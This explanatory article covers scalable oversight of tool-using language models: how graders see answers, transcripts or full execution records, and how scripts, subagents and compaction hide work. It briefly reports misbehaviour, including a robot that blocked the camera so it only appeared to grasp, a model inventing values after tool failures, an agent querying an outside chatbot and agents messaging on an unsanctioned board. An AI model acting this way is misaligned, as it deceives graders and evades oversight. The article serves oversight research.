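# Scalable oversight when a model's tools do work its grader cannot see

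## What does a grader see when a model uses tools?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work their supervisors cannot easily check. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Increasingly, they also run code, search the web and delegate tasks to other models. Developers train and test these models using a grader, which may be a person, another model or an ordinary program. The grader looks at what the model produced and scores it. The score makes similar behaviour more or less likely in future if the model is being trained, or goes into its results if it is being evaluated.

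A grader can read a whole essay, but when a model uses a program to compute a number, the grader may see only the number. How much to trust the grader's verdict depends on how much of the work the grader saw.

### From a verdict to a training signal

The basic recipe for training on human verdicts is older than today's chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach simulated robots and Atari players without giving them a ready-made score. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. The contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. A separate neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict their choices. It gives every moment of behaviour a number and adds the numbers up over a clip. If the two clips have sums $R_1$ and $R_2$,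 the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its numbers until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the reward model's scores by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, so the method needs little human labour, but it also spreads any consistent error in their judgments over everything the agent does.

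Developers also applied the recipe to language models. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its usual form. Developers collect prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and fit a reward function to those pairs. They then train the model to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

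Human judgement is slow and expensive, so another model often does the grading, usually by scoring the criteria in a rubric one by one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) collects earlier findings that model graders' verdicts shift with the position and length of a response, and that these graders can favour text they generated themselves. When the right answer is already known, a few lines of code can compare it with the model's answer and return a score. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, each of these kinds of grader (human, model and code) evaluates some portion of the model's attempt or of its result.

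### What happens in a tool call

A language model on its own can only write text, so it cannot open a web page or run a program. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, another program carries it out, and the model receives the result as text.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how a model calls tools. The developer's application sends the model a question and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. To use a tool, the model replies with a request that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The application runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back. The model then either makes another request or answers. It receives the tool's description and output, but never its code. For some tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers run this loop and may search or execute code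 several times before the developer receives a response. That response shows the calls and their results.

A tool's output can leave out much of what the tool did. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* runs code in a container, an isolated computing environment with its own memory and disk. The model receives the text that the program printed, any error messages, and a return code, which is zero for success. Anything the program computed but didn't print stays in the container, as do files it saved outside a designated output folder.

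### One question, three views

Suppose someone asks a model how many prime numbers lie below ten million. The correct count is 664,579, which anyone can look up in OEIS's *Number of primes < 10^n*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The model does not look it up. It writes a short program, a sieve, and sends it off in a tool call:

```python
n = 10_000_000
is_prime = bytearray([1]) * n
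is_prime[0] = is_prime[1] = 0
for p in range(2, int(n**0.5) + 1):
    if is_prime[p]:
        is_prime[p*p::p] = bytes(len(range(p*p, n, p)))
print(sum(is_prime))
```

The program starts by marking every number below ten million as prime, then crosses out 0 and 1. Starting from 2, it takes each number still marked and crosses out its larger multiples. It can stop at 3,162 because every composite number below ten million has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The program crosses out numbers more than twenty million times, then counts the marks that remain and prints only the total. The model reads that number and reports that there are 664,579 primes below ten million.

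A grader could see this at three levels.

In the first case, the grader sees only the question and the answer, "664,579". If it also has the correct count, it can check the answer immediately. Otherwise, it has almost no way to tell whether the answer is right. Without the third line of the program, the sieve would count 0 and 1 as primes and print 664,581, which looks just as plausible.

The second is the transcript, which records in text the messages, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs returned to the model. If the grader can read Python, it can read the seven lines and notice if one is missing. The grader can also catch a model that reports a number its program never printed.

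The third is the execution record, which covers everything the tools did, including steps whose results never returned to the model. It adds little for the sieve above, because the transcript contains the whole program and anyone can rerun it. But suppose the model had written two lines, one importing a function called `count_primes` from a file already in the container and one printing its result. The transcript would show a sensible-looking call and a correct number. Only the execution record would show whether the function ran a sieve, read the number from a saved file or called another model. Anthropic's container also allows programmatic tool calling, in which the model's program makes many tool calls and returns only its final output.

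An Anthropic guide calls the transcript the complete record of an attempt, which for Anthropic's own interface means the full list of messages. That list leaves out what a program did between receiving a request and returning a result. The guide separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the attempt. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader who checks the database sees one item from the execution record, the final state, but not the steps that led to it.

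Working systems use all of these views. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve competition mathematics with a code interpreter. Whenever the model finished a piece of code, a sandbox ran it and added the output or error message to the text before the model continued. The grader was a fixed rule that checked only the final answer, giving 1 if it matched the correct one and −1 otherwise. Feng and colleagues left out any reward for code that ran, partly to give the model less to exploit. *ToRL* (2025) describes a very similar reward with an optional deduction of 0.5 for code that would not run. With this option, the grader also takes into account whether the code ran, but the default experiments did not use it.

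*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) grades at the transcript level. GPT-5 writes one rubric for each task, and a smaller model that can see the sequence of tool calls scores the attempts against it. A grader with only the answer could not use three of the rubric's four headings, which cover the choice of tools, the accuracy of the inputs, and whether the claims rest on what the tools returned. SAURON, the grader in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, comes closest to the third level. It checks claims against the final state and the execution trace before it uses them to judge any criterion. The surrounding software's logging determines how much such a trace shows of what happened inside a program.

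### What scalable oversight is for

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that keeps working once models reach broadly human-level performance. Training on human feedback works while people can tell good work from bad, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) argues that the feedback will have to stay accurate even as models pass expert level on important tasks. Most proposals try to use AI to strengthen the supervisor. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, acting as the grader, decides which is right.

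Researchers studying weak-to-strong supervision keep the supervisor weak and measure how much a stronger model can learn from its flawed labels. In OpenAI's original experiment, as Huang and colleagues summarise it, a GPT-2-level model supervised the far stronger GPT-4, and the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI scored such results by the performance gap recovered, which is how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling is closed by training on weak labels.

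Researchers can tell whether an oversight method worked only if someone can check the model's work. Sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, meets this requirement by using tasks on which a model is already more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the results only at the end. In one illustration, people with no medical training try to make a model give only sound medical advice.

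Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with fixed correct labels in place of the experts. Participants answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. They beat the model alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they lacked specialist knowledge. On QuALITY, a reading test, they were competent readers but had only five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30, so they had to rely on the model for much of what was in it. The time limit, rather than a tool, restricted what the supervisor saw. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has since applied the sandwich design to non-experts who direct a model to build software, where reviewing a large codebase already takes considerable expertise.

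### The verdict covers what was in view

A grader can judge only what it can see. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on its work with Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects and was scored by people watching video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to have a grip. Recognising a grasp takes no special expertise, but the evaluators could not judge depth from that angle. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

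A grader can also reach a wrong verdict because its criteria are flawed. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. A fuller record of the model's work would not have fixed the test's criteria.

Tool use changes what a grader sees because it moves some of the work from the model's written reasoning into programs. As Feng and colleagues trained a model to use a code interpreter, its average response became about 40% shorter, the share of responses containing code rose to nearly 98%, and the average amount of code per response grew almost fivefold. They attribute the initial drop in length to short programs replacing long written calculations. Developers have good reason to want models to use tools this way. On the 2024 AIME, a hard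 American mathematics competition, the model with the interpreter scored 67.0% after 400 training steps, while a text-only version trained from the same base model scored 40.0% after more than a thousand.

A grader at the second level could have read all of that code in the transcript, but the grader that trained the model was given only the final answer. Reinforcement learning applies the score to everything the model wrote in the attempt, including the code, so each correct answer also made the steps behind it more likely, even if those steps were unsound.

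## How does computation leave the grader's view?

Tool use moves work out of the grader's view in several ways. In the simplest case, the model makes a single call that returns a result. In the most complex, it trains another model and then uses that model as a tool. As the cases get more complex, the transcript generally contains less of the work, and rerunning the steps recovers less of what is missing.

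### Single calls and short programs

Suppose a model makes an ordinary tool call to convert 250 euros into dollars. The transcript keeps the function's name, the amount and the answer. With both OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces, the function runs in the developer's application, so the exchange rate and the steps the function took to find it stay there. Someone with access to the function can call it again, but the second call will use the new rate, and the old one is lost unless the application logged it.

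A grader can recover more of the computation when the model writes the program itself. In the prime-counting example, the transcript includes all of the sieve's code but doesn't show the numbers being crossed out. Rerunning the code reproduces every one of those steps because it uses no outside data, and a grader could add a line to print when the sieve crosses out 91.

A program that depends on the time, a random number or a web page may behave differently when it is run again. Some developers limit these dependencies. The runtime in OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* starts each program in an environment with no direct network access and nothing left over from earlier programs. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts in which asking for the current time or a random number causes an error, so that a restarted script makes the same requests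 as before.

### One script for twenty employees

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a setup in which the model writes Python code that calls the developer's tools as ordinary functions. The code runs in a container, pausing at each tool call until the developer's application supplies the result. The model receives only the final output, after the code finishes.

*Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) presents Anthropic's standard example, in which a manager wants to know which members of a 20-person team overspent their quarterly travel budget. With ordinary calls, the model fetches each person's expenses, 50 to 100 lines at a time, and adds up more than 2,000 lines itself. With programmatic tool calling, a script fetches the expenses, adds them up and compares them with the budgets, and the model sees only the two or three people who overspent.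 Anthropic says this reduces 200 KB of raw data to 1 KB of results. Elsewhere, the post gives the raw data as more than 50 KB, which would still make the results at least 50 times smaller.

In simplified form, the core of the script looks like this:

```python
for person in team:
    items = get_expenses(person["id"], "Q3")
    spent = sum(item["amount"] for item in items)
    if spent > limit[person["level"]]:
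        print(person["name"], spent, limit[person["level"]])
```

Now add an invented bug. The script adds up every amount that the expense tool returns. Suppose this company's system lists refunds as positive amounts and marks them with a separate label, `refund`. An employee called Priya has a limit of \$10,000. She charged \$10,600 in travel and got \$1,400 back for a cancelled flight, so she really spent \$9,200. The script adds the refund when it should subtract it:

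$$10{,}600 + 1{,}400 = 12{,}000$$

It prints Priya's name, and the model reports that she overspent by \$2,000.

A grader who sees only the answer has a name and two plausible figures, and no particular reason to doubt them. A grader with the transcript can also read the script, including the line that adds up the amounts. That line is correct only if the company records refunds as negative numbers, which the script doesn't show. A careful reader might ask how refunds are recorded, and the tool's description might answer that, since Anthropic advises developers to document what their tools return. But only the execution record contains Priya's expenses, including the refund. Even with that record, a grader has to notice one line in 2,000 or think to search for "refund".

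Running the script again on the same data would print \$12,000 again. A second run exposes the bug only if somebody changes the script to print the individual expenses too.

The developer's application can log those expense records because it supplied each one, and Anthropic recommends logging all calls and results when debugging. Each call also carries a label that identifies the script that made it. The logs help a grader only if the developer passes them on.

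### Why developers adopt it

Developers have practical reasons to keep much of the data away from the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and developers pay for that text by the token, which is a word or part of one. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models also recall details less accurately as the window fills up. A script can discard irrelevant data before the model reads it, and can make 20 tool calls in a row without waiting for the model to respond to each.

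Programmatic tool calling improved performance on search benchmarks by an average of 11% with 24% fewer input tokens, according to Anthropic's documentation. The figures come from Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), which compares two Claude models on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, with and without code that filters search results. In BrowseComp, a model must find one fact that is hard to find online. In DeepSearchQA, it must find every correct answer to a research question, and both missing and wrong answers lower its F1 score.

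| Benchmark | Model | Without filtering | With filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (accuracy) | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 |
| BrowseComp (accuracy) | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 |
| DeepSearchQA (F1) | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 |
| DeepSearchQA (F1) | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 |

The four gains average 11 percentage points, or about 25% relative to the starting scores, so calling the result "11%" understates it. Using fewer input tokens didn't always lower the cost. When Anthropic weighted tokens by price, usage fell for Sonnet 4.6 but rose for Opus 4.6.

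How much a script saves depends heavily on the task. Anthropic reports 37% fewer tokens on complex research tasks. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, it found that billed input tokens fell by about 38% with no change in accuracy. But on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that need only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. These are all the vendor's own measurements, but the pattern makes sense because a script saves most when it has a lot of data to discard. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to use scripts on the tasks where the most data is hidden from the grader.

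Benchmark scores already depend on programmatic tool calling. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026) uses it, along with automatic summaries of long conversations, to reproduce Anthropic's published results on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA.

OpenAI recommends ordinary tool calls over calls made by a program when each result needs fresh judgement, when an action needs approval, or when the answer has to preserve citations. It also suggests that a program return the evidence for its answer. In one example, a script that calculates a stock shortage also reports 42 units available and 31 requested, so a reader can check that the shortage is zero. A reader would have seen Priya's refund if the budget script had printed charges and refunds separately, but a model that overlooked refunds would have had no reason to print them.

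### The model may not know either

Questioning the model may not help a grader who doubts its answer. In the budget check, the model's context window contains its own script and one printed line about Priya, but not the individual expenses, so they can't appear in its written reasoning or its reply. If the grader asks which expenses took Priya over the limit, the model can run another script to find out, or it can make up a plausible answer.

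Developers sometimes want to keep data out of the model's view. An Anthropic post presents this partly as a privacy feature, since a script can copy customers' email addresses and phone numbers from a spreadsheet into a sales database without the model reading them. The post also describes a script that goes through a 10,000-row spreadsheet and shows the model five rows. If the script picked the wrong five, questioning the model would not reveal what was in the other 9,995.

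Even results that reached the model may not stay in its context. When a conversation grows too long, agent software often replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. A lighter version deletes only old tool results. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* gives edge-case requirements and explicit prohibitions as examples of what can disappear. By the time a grader asks about the model's earlier work, the model may have only a summary of it.

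### Functions that outlive the task

A model can also save working code for later. Anthropic encourages this and describes agents that gradually build a toolbox of their own functions. In Claude Code, a user can turn a model-written script into a command that anyone with a copy of the project can run by name.

Suppose the model saves its budget script as a function called `over_budget`. Next quarter it needs only two lines, one to load the function and one to call it. As with `count_primes`, the transcript shows only the call and its result. The line that adds up refunds is in a file from three months earlier. A grader with the transcript could have read that line the first time. Now the bug repeats every quarter, and no new code prompts anyone to review it.

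Anyone who has the file can still read and run it, but someone, or the model itself, may have changed it since the old answer was produced. Running the current version would then perform a different calculation from the one behind that answer. Storing the exact version with each transcript solves this problem, much as programmers do with version control. Anthropic's Claude Code partly does this for workflow scripts by writing each run's script to a file, which users can compare with the script from an earlier run.

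### Subagents and recursive calls

A subagent is another instance of a model that does part of a task. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent's tool calls and their results stay in its own conversation, and only its final message returns to the model that started it. That model may summarise the message again in its own answer. Anthropic says a subagent might use tens of thousands of tokens and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Subagents can also start their own subagents, by default up to three layers deep.

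When a model delegates work to a subagent, the main transcript includes the instructions and the subagent's report, but not what the subagent saw and left out of the report. For example, a subagent that reviews forty files for security problems might report two problems and omit that it couldn't open one of the files. Claude Code stores each subagent's full transcript separately, so a grader with access to it could find the omission.

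Rerunning a subagent is a poor substitute for a record of its original run. A model's output is usually partly random, so a second subagent with the same instructions may open different files and reach a different conclusion. A disagreement between the two would be a reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't show what the original subagent did.

A script can also start many subagents. In Anthropic's dynamic workflows, the model writes a script that can run up to 1,000 of them. The script keeps their results in its own variables, and the user gets one report at the end. If 1,000 subagents each used 20,000 tokens, that report would summarize 20 million tokens of work, which would take roughly a thousand hours to read.

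A workflow can remove failures before the grader sees its output. Anthropic's example script sends one subagent to check each file in a folder for missing login checks, and its last line deletes empty results, including those from subagents that failed. The progress display still shows the failures, but the returned list doesn't show which files went unchecked. Anthropic's built-in research workflow has subagents cross-check the claims they find, and leaves claims that fail the check out of the report. This probably makes the report more reliable, but readers can't tell how many claims the workflow rejected, or why.

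When a user restarts an interrupted workflow, subagents that had already finished usually return their saved results. Reusing these results saves time and money but doesn't check whether they are correct, because wrong results are returned in the same way.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a programming environment, and the main model at first sees only the input's length and beginning. It then writes code that cuts the input into pieces and calls a model on each piece, often in a loop. When the code prints something long, the main model sees only a shortened version. The final answer can also be a variable, so the system may return text that the main model has never read in full.

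Developers might accept this because it can greatly improve performance. In one test, GPT-5 had to answer questions from 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens, but its context window holds only 272,000. Alone, it scored zero because the documents didn't fit. As the main model in Zhang and colleagues' system, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling its calls to other models, it scored 91.3% at an average cost of 99 cents per question. Most of that improvement came from storing the documents outside the model, since a version without those calls scored 88.0%.

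The calls mattered more on a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a dataset. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, the version without calls scored 43.9, and the version with calls scored 58.0. The best score, 76.0, came from the system with the most layers between the main model and the data, in which Zhang and colleagues let the called models make further calls, up to three levels deep.

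*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) expresses the general idea in notation. Let $\mathbf{x}_t$ be the whole sequence of text after $t$ steps. An ordinary language model reads all of $\mathbf{x}_t$ before adding to it. A recursive model reads only $\Pi_{\mathrm{rec}}(\mathbf{x}_t)$, the part that belongs to the subproblem it is currently solving. When it finishes the subproblem, it passes only the answer back to the larger problem. The complete sequence still exists, so a developer could give it to a grader, but no instance of the model needs to have read all of it.

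### A model trained for the job

A model could also train a smaller model and use it as a tool. Suppose the company's expense lines don't show which ones count as travel. The model labels 500 of them, trains a small classifier on those labels, and changes its budget script to add up only the lines the classifier marks as travel. The transcript keeps the training code and perhaps the labels. Rerunning the classifier on the same line should give the same result, but no reason for it. A full execution record might show that the classifier gave a \$300 dinner a 93% probability of being travel. The classifier computed that probability using a file of numbers, and nobody can simply look up the reason in it.

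There is little direct evidence about models doing this on their own. In the closest documented case, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 recorded runs of a much larger one. This raised its scores by a median of 28% across four tests, so a modest number of examples from a stronger model can change a weaker one considerably. But people designed the training and filtered the examples, and the trained model served as the main model in their system rather than as a tool for the larger one.

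### Four reasons a grader can't see a step

A grader's options for dealing with a missing step depend on why it is missing. The step may be unrecorded, recorded but not shown, or shown but too long to read or impossible to understand.

The running total in Priya's budget script goes unrecorded unless the script prints or saves it before ending, but anyone with the script and the expense data can recompute it. A reply from an outside service is harder to reconstruct, because it may come with no account of how the service produced it. In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in a training run had queried an outside chatbot.

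In other cases the record exists but the grader lacks access to it. Anthropic's *Web search tool* returns the address and title of each page it finds, but it encrypts the page's content. The developer can send that content back for the model to use but cannot read it. If a script ran the searches, one setting removes the finished searches and their results from the response. With OpenAI's interface, developers have to request the output of executed code and the sources of a web search, and the option for including the model's reasoning returns an encrypted version. The grader can also lack access to a subagent's work when it is recorded in a separate transcript. Whoever controls such a record can share it until it is deleted. Anthropic, for example, keeps container data for up to 30 days.

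Full access doesn't help much if the record is longer than anyone can read. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. Software can shorten the record. Claude Code's progress display, for example, shows a subagent's recent tool calls and only the beginning of each result. But this gives the grader another partial view, which may omit the line that matters.

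A record can also be short and complete but unintelligible to its grader. A grader who can't read Python can't follow the sieve's seven lines, though a more skilled grader could easily. Knowing Python wouldn't help a grader work out why the classifier counted a dinner as travel. But a grader can catch the mistake about Priya using only her list of expenses and some subtraction.

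## How does this differ from a model that is more capable than its grader?

An experienced accountant who saw only the answer could approve the report about Priya, but would find the mistake in a minute if given the list of expenses. Much of the research on scalable oversight deals with a different problem, in which the grader has all the relevant information and still can't tell whether the work is right.

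The second problem is a capability gap. The model can do or understand something the grader can't, even when both see the same material. The accountant's problem is partial observation, where the grader sees only part of the work that determined the answer. This can happen even to a grader far more capable than the model.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate the two formally. Let $\xi$ be everything that happened during an attempt and $o$ what the grader observes of it. The grader cares about certain features of the attempt, such as whether the answer is correct, and values feature $\omega$ at $R_\omega$. The feature is really present to the degree $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$, but the grader believes it is present to the degree $\epsilon_\omega(o)$. The score that the attempt deserves and the score that the grader gives it are then

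$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

Suppose a report earns one point if it is correct and none otherwise. The report about Priya is wrong, so it deserves 0, but a grader who finds it convincing might be 90% confident that it is correct and give it 0.9. The grader may be wrong because $o$ leaves out the refund, but a grader can also be wrong when $o$ leaves out nothing. Lang and Forré give the example of someone judging an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, who may have every line of the proof but lack the competence to tell whether it works.

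### Handing over the full record

We can tell which problem a grader has by giving it the full record and checking whether it can now find the error. The accountant finds the refund, so her problem was partial observation. The full record wouldn't help a grader who can't read Python find the error in the prime-counting sieve that is missing its third line, because that grader has a capability gap.

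Some graders can't see the tools' work and wouldn't understand it if they could, so giving them a record of that work won't help on its own. A second step is to give the same record to an expert. If the expert finds the error and the original grader doesn't, the grader lacked understanding. If the expert can't find it either, the record may be incomplete, or nobody may be able to interpret it.

The test works only on errors that somebody already knows about, because otherwise a grader who reports no problem might be right. It also needs a record to give the grader. Experimenters can arrange both. For example, Kenton and colleagues withheld an article from their judges in some conditions and supplied it in another. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) counts tool use as a third kind of asymmetry, after information and capability.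 But lacking a calculator can create either of the other two, since the grader may be unable to redo a sum that it can see, or may never see the sum.

Telling the two problems apart matters because their remedies differ. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) calls partial observation "tractable", meaning that better methods could deal with it while developers go on training models on human feedback. It calls the difficulty of judging hard tasks "fundamental", because solving it would take a different approach. The "tractable" label fits the accountant, who needs only a list, but it fits less well when nobody recorded the missing step.

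### A strong grader and a weaker model

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model does when its tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 questions about data in fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance, and forced the model to call a tool that always failed. The tool either reported an error or reported success but returned a blank, a redacted value or a garbage string.

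The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, usually admitted that it had no answer. But on the 688 questions in the main analysis, with a prompt typical of deployed systems, it gave a dishonest response 14.1% of the time. Nearly all of these responses stated a value that the tool had not supplied, and the rest gave a false reason for refusing. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but redacted the value.

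The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family. A reply such as "The current balance is \$4,182.30" looks fine by itself, but this grader could see what the tool had returned. In a sample of 30 responses that a person had also labelled, it caught all ten fabrications. Sethi and colleagues didn't measure how many it would have missed without the tool's output. Without that output, greater capability seems unlikely to help a grader tell an invented balance from a real one.

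Sethi and colleagues did find wrong verdicts caused by another gap in what a grader sees. Each tool had a declaration, a short description of what it could look up. On 336 questions, the user asked for something outside that description, so a model that declined for this reason was telling the truth. They report that a judge without the declaration mistakes such a refusal for a false excuse. A human annotator reviewed ten such refusals that the judge had marked as false excuses and agreed with none of the verdicts. A strong grader can therefore misjudge a weaker model's honest answer because it lacks a few lines of documentation.

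*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) shows the reverse case, in which a grader has the right evidence but misreads it. Language models checked claims in chess commentary with the help of chess tools. The tools gave correct output, but the models still misinterpreted claims, lost track of the board and made mistakes in combining the evidence.

| | Grader sees the full record | Grader sees part of it |
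|---|---|---|
| **Capable grader** | An accountant with Priya's expenses finds the refund. | The same accountant reads only that Priya overspent by \$2,000. A large model judges a smaller model's account balance without the tool's output. |
| **Weak grader** | Someone who can't read Python has the whole faulty sieve. A judge misreads a correct chess analysis. | A patient reads a treatment recommendation but none of the studies that the model's script searched. |

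Making the model less capable would help in the bottom left cell if the grader could then follow its work. It would not help the accountant in the top right. The patient would need both the studies and enough medical knowledge to judge them.

### How view and understanding combine

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much each problem can matter. Suppose an error is in the grader's view with probability $v$, and the grader understands an error that it sees with probability $c$. If the two are independent, the grader catches the error with probability

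$$P(\text{caught}) = v \times c$$

| | Understands 60% of what it sees | Understands 90% of what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| **20% of errors in view** | 12% | 18% |
| **80% of errors in view** | 48% | 72% |

A grader in the top left cell has only 20% of errors in view and catches 12%. A far better grader would catch 18%, and even a perfect one couldn't catch more than 20%. Giving the original grader the missing logs raises detection to 48%. But if 90% of errors are already in view and the grader understands only 20% of them, showing it everything raises detection from 18% to just 20%.

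The jump to 48% assumes that the grader understands the newly visible errors as well as those it could already see, but the new ones may be harder. If it understands only 30% of them, the extra logs add $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$, and the total is 30%. More material can also distract the grader from errors it used to catch.

Independence also fails in the other direction, because a capable grader often sees more. For example, it may find a total suspicious and ask for the items behind it. The chess judges had to decide which tools to call, so a judge who chose badly might never see the relevant evidence. The illustration also leaves out false alarms, such as the verdicts against honest refusals.

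### When the record is too long

A record might have a million steps, each as simple as one subtraction. At five seconds a step, checking them all would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks. A grader who has the whole record but checks only a thousand steps has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a single faulty step, so access to the record does little to make the error visible.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested model graders on 148 unabridged records of AI agents answering research questions or fixing software bugs. The records averaged about 287,000 tokens for the research tasks and 617,000 for the bug fixes, and the longest was 7.5 million tokens. Four people with software expertise marked 841 errors in the records, and the graders had to name the type of each error and the step where it occurred.

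The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time on the research tasks and 5% on the bug fixes. The bug-fixing records were too long for three of the eight models to attempt. Scores fell as the records got longer, though longer records may also come from harder tasks. The models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current graders can do.

The human annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each record. Reading 287,000 tokens in full would take a person around 14 hours, so they must have skipped most of the text. Their expertise presumably saved reading time because they knew where errors were likely to be.

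A shortage of reading time is arguably a third kind of gap, alongside gaps in view and understanding. The grader in the million-step example has every step and understands each one, so it needs neither more access nor more skill. Casper and colleagues list limited time separately from partial observation and hard tasks, but they also point out that a shortage of time or attention can amount to partial observation even when all the information is available.

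That second description seems better for a person who stops at page 50, since they never saw the error on page 400. It doesn't fit a model that processes the whole record at once and overlooks the same error, because that model received the evidence and failed to use it. Too little reading time therefore widens one of the two existing gaps, depending on how the grader reads. Still, anyone running the handover test should give the grader plenty of time as well as the record, because otherwise a lack of time will look like a lack of understanding.

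Sometimes organising the reading better is enough to help a grader find more errors, without more access or a smarter model. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), one general-purpose judge located 31% of 281 errors from the *TRAIL* research tasks, while a set of narrower judges, each looking at one aspect such as tool calls or adherence to the plan, located 86%. Some of that gain may come from raising more flags, since the judge for adherence to the plan found many errors but also raised many false alarms. Giving the general-purpose judge a description of how the agent was built raised its share from 31% to 49%, so part of what it needed was outside the record, as with the missing tool declarations.

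Graders can miss serious errors even when they have extra time. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking a model's summaries with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors.

### Code and networks that are hard to read

By the handover test, a grader who can't follow a model's code has a capability gap, whether or not a tool ran the code. But seeing more might still help the grader. A person who can't follow the faulty sieve could understand a printed list that began with 0 and 1, neither of which is prime. Whether the grader "sees the work" therefore depends partly on how the work is presented.

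A trained network, such as the classifier that counted a \$300 dinner as travel, is a harder case. Even with the full record, an expert might not find the reason for that result, and the model that trained the classifier might not either. Both the model and its grader rely on a tool that neither understands, so this isn't a case of the model knowing more than its grader.

If the full record includes the receipt, the grader can use it to judge whether the dinner was really travel and ignore the classifier's numbers. The record hardly helps the grader judge whether the classifier will treat next year's dinners correctly. For that, the grader would need to understand the pattern the classifier learned, or test the classifier on many more examples.

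### Does a checker have to be stronger than the model?

If capability gaps were the whole problem, one might expect a checker to become more useful the further it was ahead of the model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested this with seven small models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. One model answered a question, and a second model, the verifier, read the question and the answer. The researchers then measured how surprising the verifier found the answer, using the probabilities $p_v$ that it assigned to each of the answer's $T$ tokens:

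$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The score would be 2 if the verifier gave every token a probability of one half, and 100 if it gave every token a probability of one in a hundred. In one example, a model's answer gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The verifier assigns "1942" a low probability, which results in a high score and suggests a mistake.

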